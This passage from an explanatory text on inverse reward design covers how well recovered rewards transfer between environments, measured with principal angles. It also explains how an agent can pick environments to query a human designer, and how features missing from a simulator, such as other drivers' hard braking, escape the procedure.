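Two environments can satisfy a rank condition and still be nearly useless together. Suppose the café in the second building is open 90% of the time, and the visitor finds out only after entering the library. Her log odds of entering are then 1.9 instead of 2, so she enters 87% of the time instead of 88%. In theory, this difference still determines both rewards, but someone would have to watch roughly 7,000 visits to each building to detect it reliably, compared with about 50 if the café were closed.

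*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this precise with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines or planes to spaces with more dimensions. Each environment has a space of reward changes that its expert's behaviour can't reveal. The first principal angle between two of these spaces is always zero, and the second measures how much the environments differ in ways that affect transfer. The larger the second angle, the better the recovered reward transfers to a new environment. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large enough second angle allows transfer to arbitrary dynamics. If the dynamics are so similar that even the largest angle is small, transfer is guaranteed only locally.

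An agent could use these angles to discard candidate environments that are too similar to earlier ones before it estimates any information gain. The angles depend only on how the environments work, so the designer wouldn't have to write anything first.

### From demonstrations to proxies

The theorems don't apply directly to designed proxies. They assume that the learner knows how often the expert takes every action, and can infer the size of each reward from these frequencies. A proxy usually gives one approved behaviour per environment. In IRD, the designer's choice of proxy is random, but the agent observes it only once. To estimate how often the designer would choose each proxy, the equivalent of the 88% or 73%, the agent would need many independent proxies for the same environment.

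Without knowing how often the designer chooses each behaviour, the agent learns only that she prefers one to the alternatives. It can still measure the size of a reward by varying the environment until her choice changes. Amin and Singh do this with an error-free expert by offering her a gamble between the best and worst states and adjusting the odds until she is indifferent between the gamble and a third state. If they can build any environment, the number of environments they need grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision.

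For grass, the agent could adjust the length of the detour. If the penalty is between 0 and 10 steps per cell, the agent could determine it to within 0.08 using seven well-chosen yards, as long as the designer makes no mistakes.

Strange or dangerous environments are easier to test with proxies than with demonstrations, provided that a simulator can produce them. A demonstrator has to perform the task in every new environment, while a designer only has to judge what the agent does in the simulator.

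### Features missing from the simulator

The agent can propose only environments that its simulator can represent. According to He and Dragan, their method works best when the development set covers every situation the agent will meet after deployment, and otherwise it may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

If a feature is absent from the simulator and the prior treats the weights as independent, the expected information gain about that feature's weight is zero in every candidate environment, because the weight cancels from the likelihood, as lava's did. The agent will therefore never propose an environment to test the feature, and it can run out of informative candidates while still completely uncertain about it.

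The problem is easier if the simulator can show something that the reward's feature list leaves out, because the designer may then notice the bad behaviour and add a feature. He and Dragan allow for this. The agent returns to all the earlier proxies, computes the new feature's totals in their environments, and infers the posterior again with one more weight. It can't just update its particles, because they contain no value for the new weight.

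In the driving simulator, the other cars keep a constant speed even when the autonomous car cuts in front of them. A designer who cares about not forcing other drivers to brake hard will therefore never see this problem in any environment the simulator can produce. The deployment environments came from the same simulator, so the low regret measured there includes no penalty for causing hard braking. Someone has to notice the omission outside the procedure, for example on a real road, and extend the simulator before the agent can query the designer about it.
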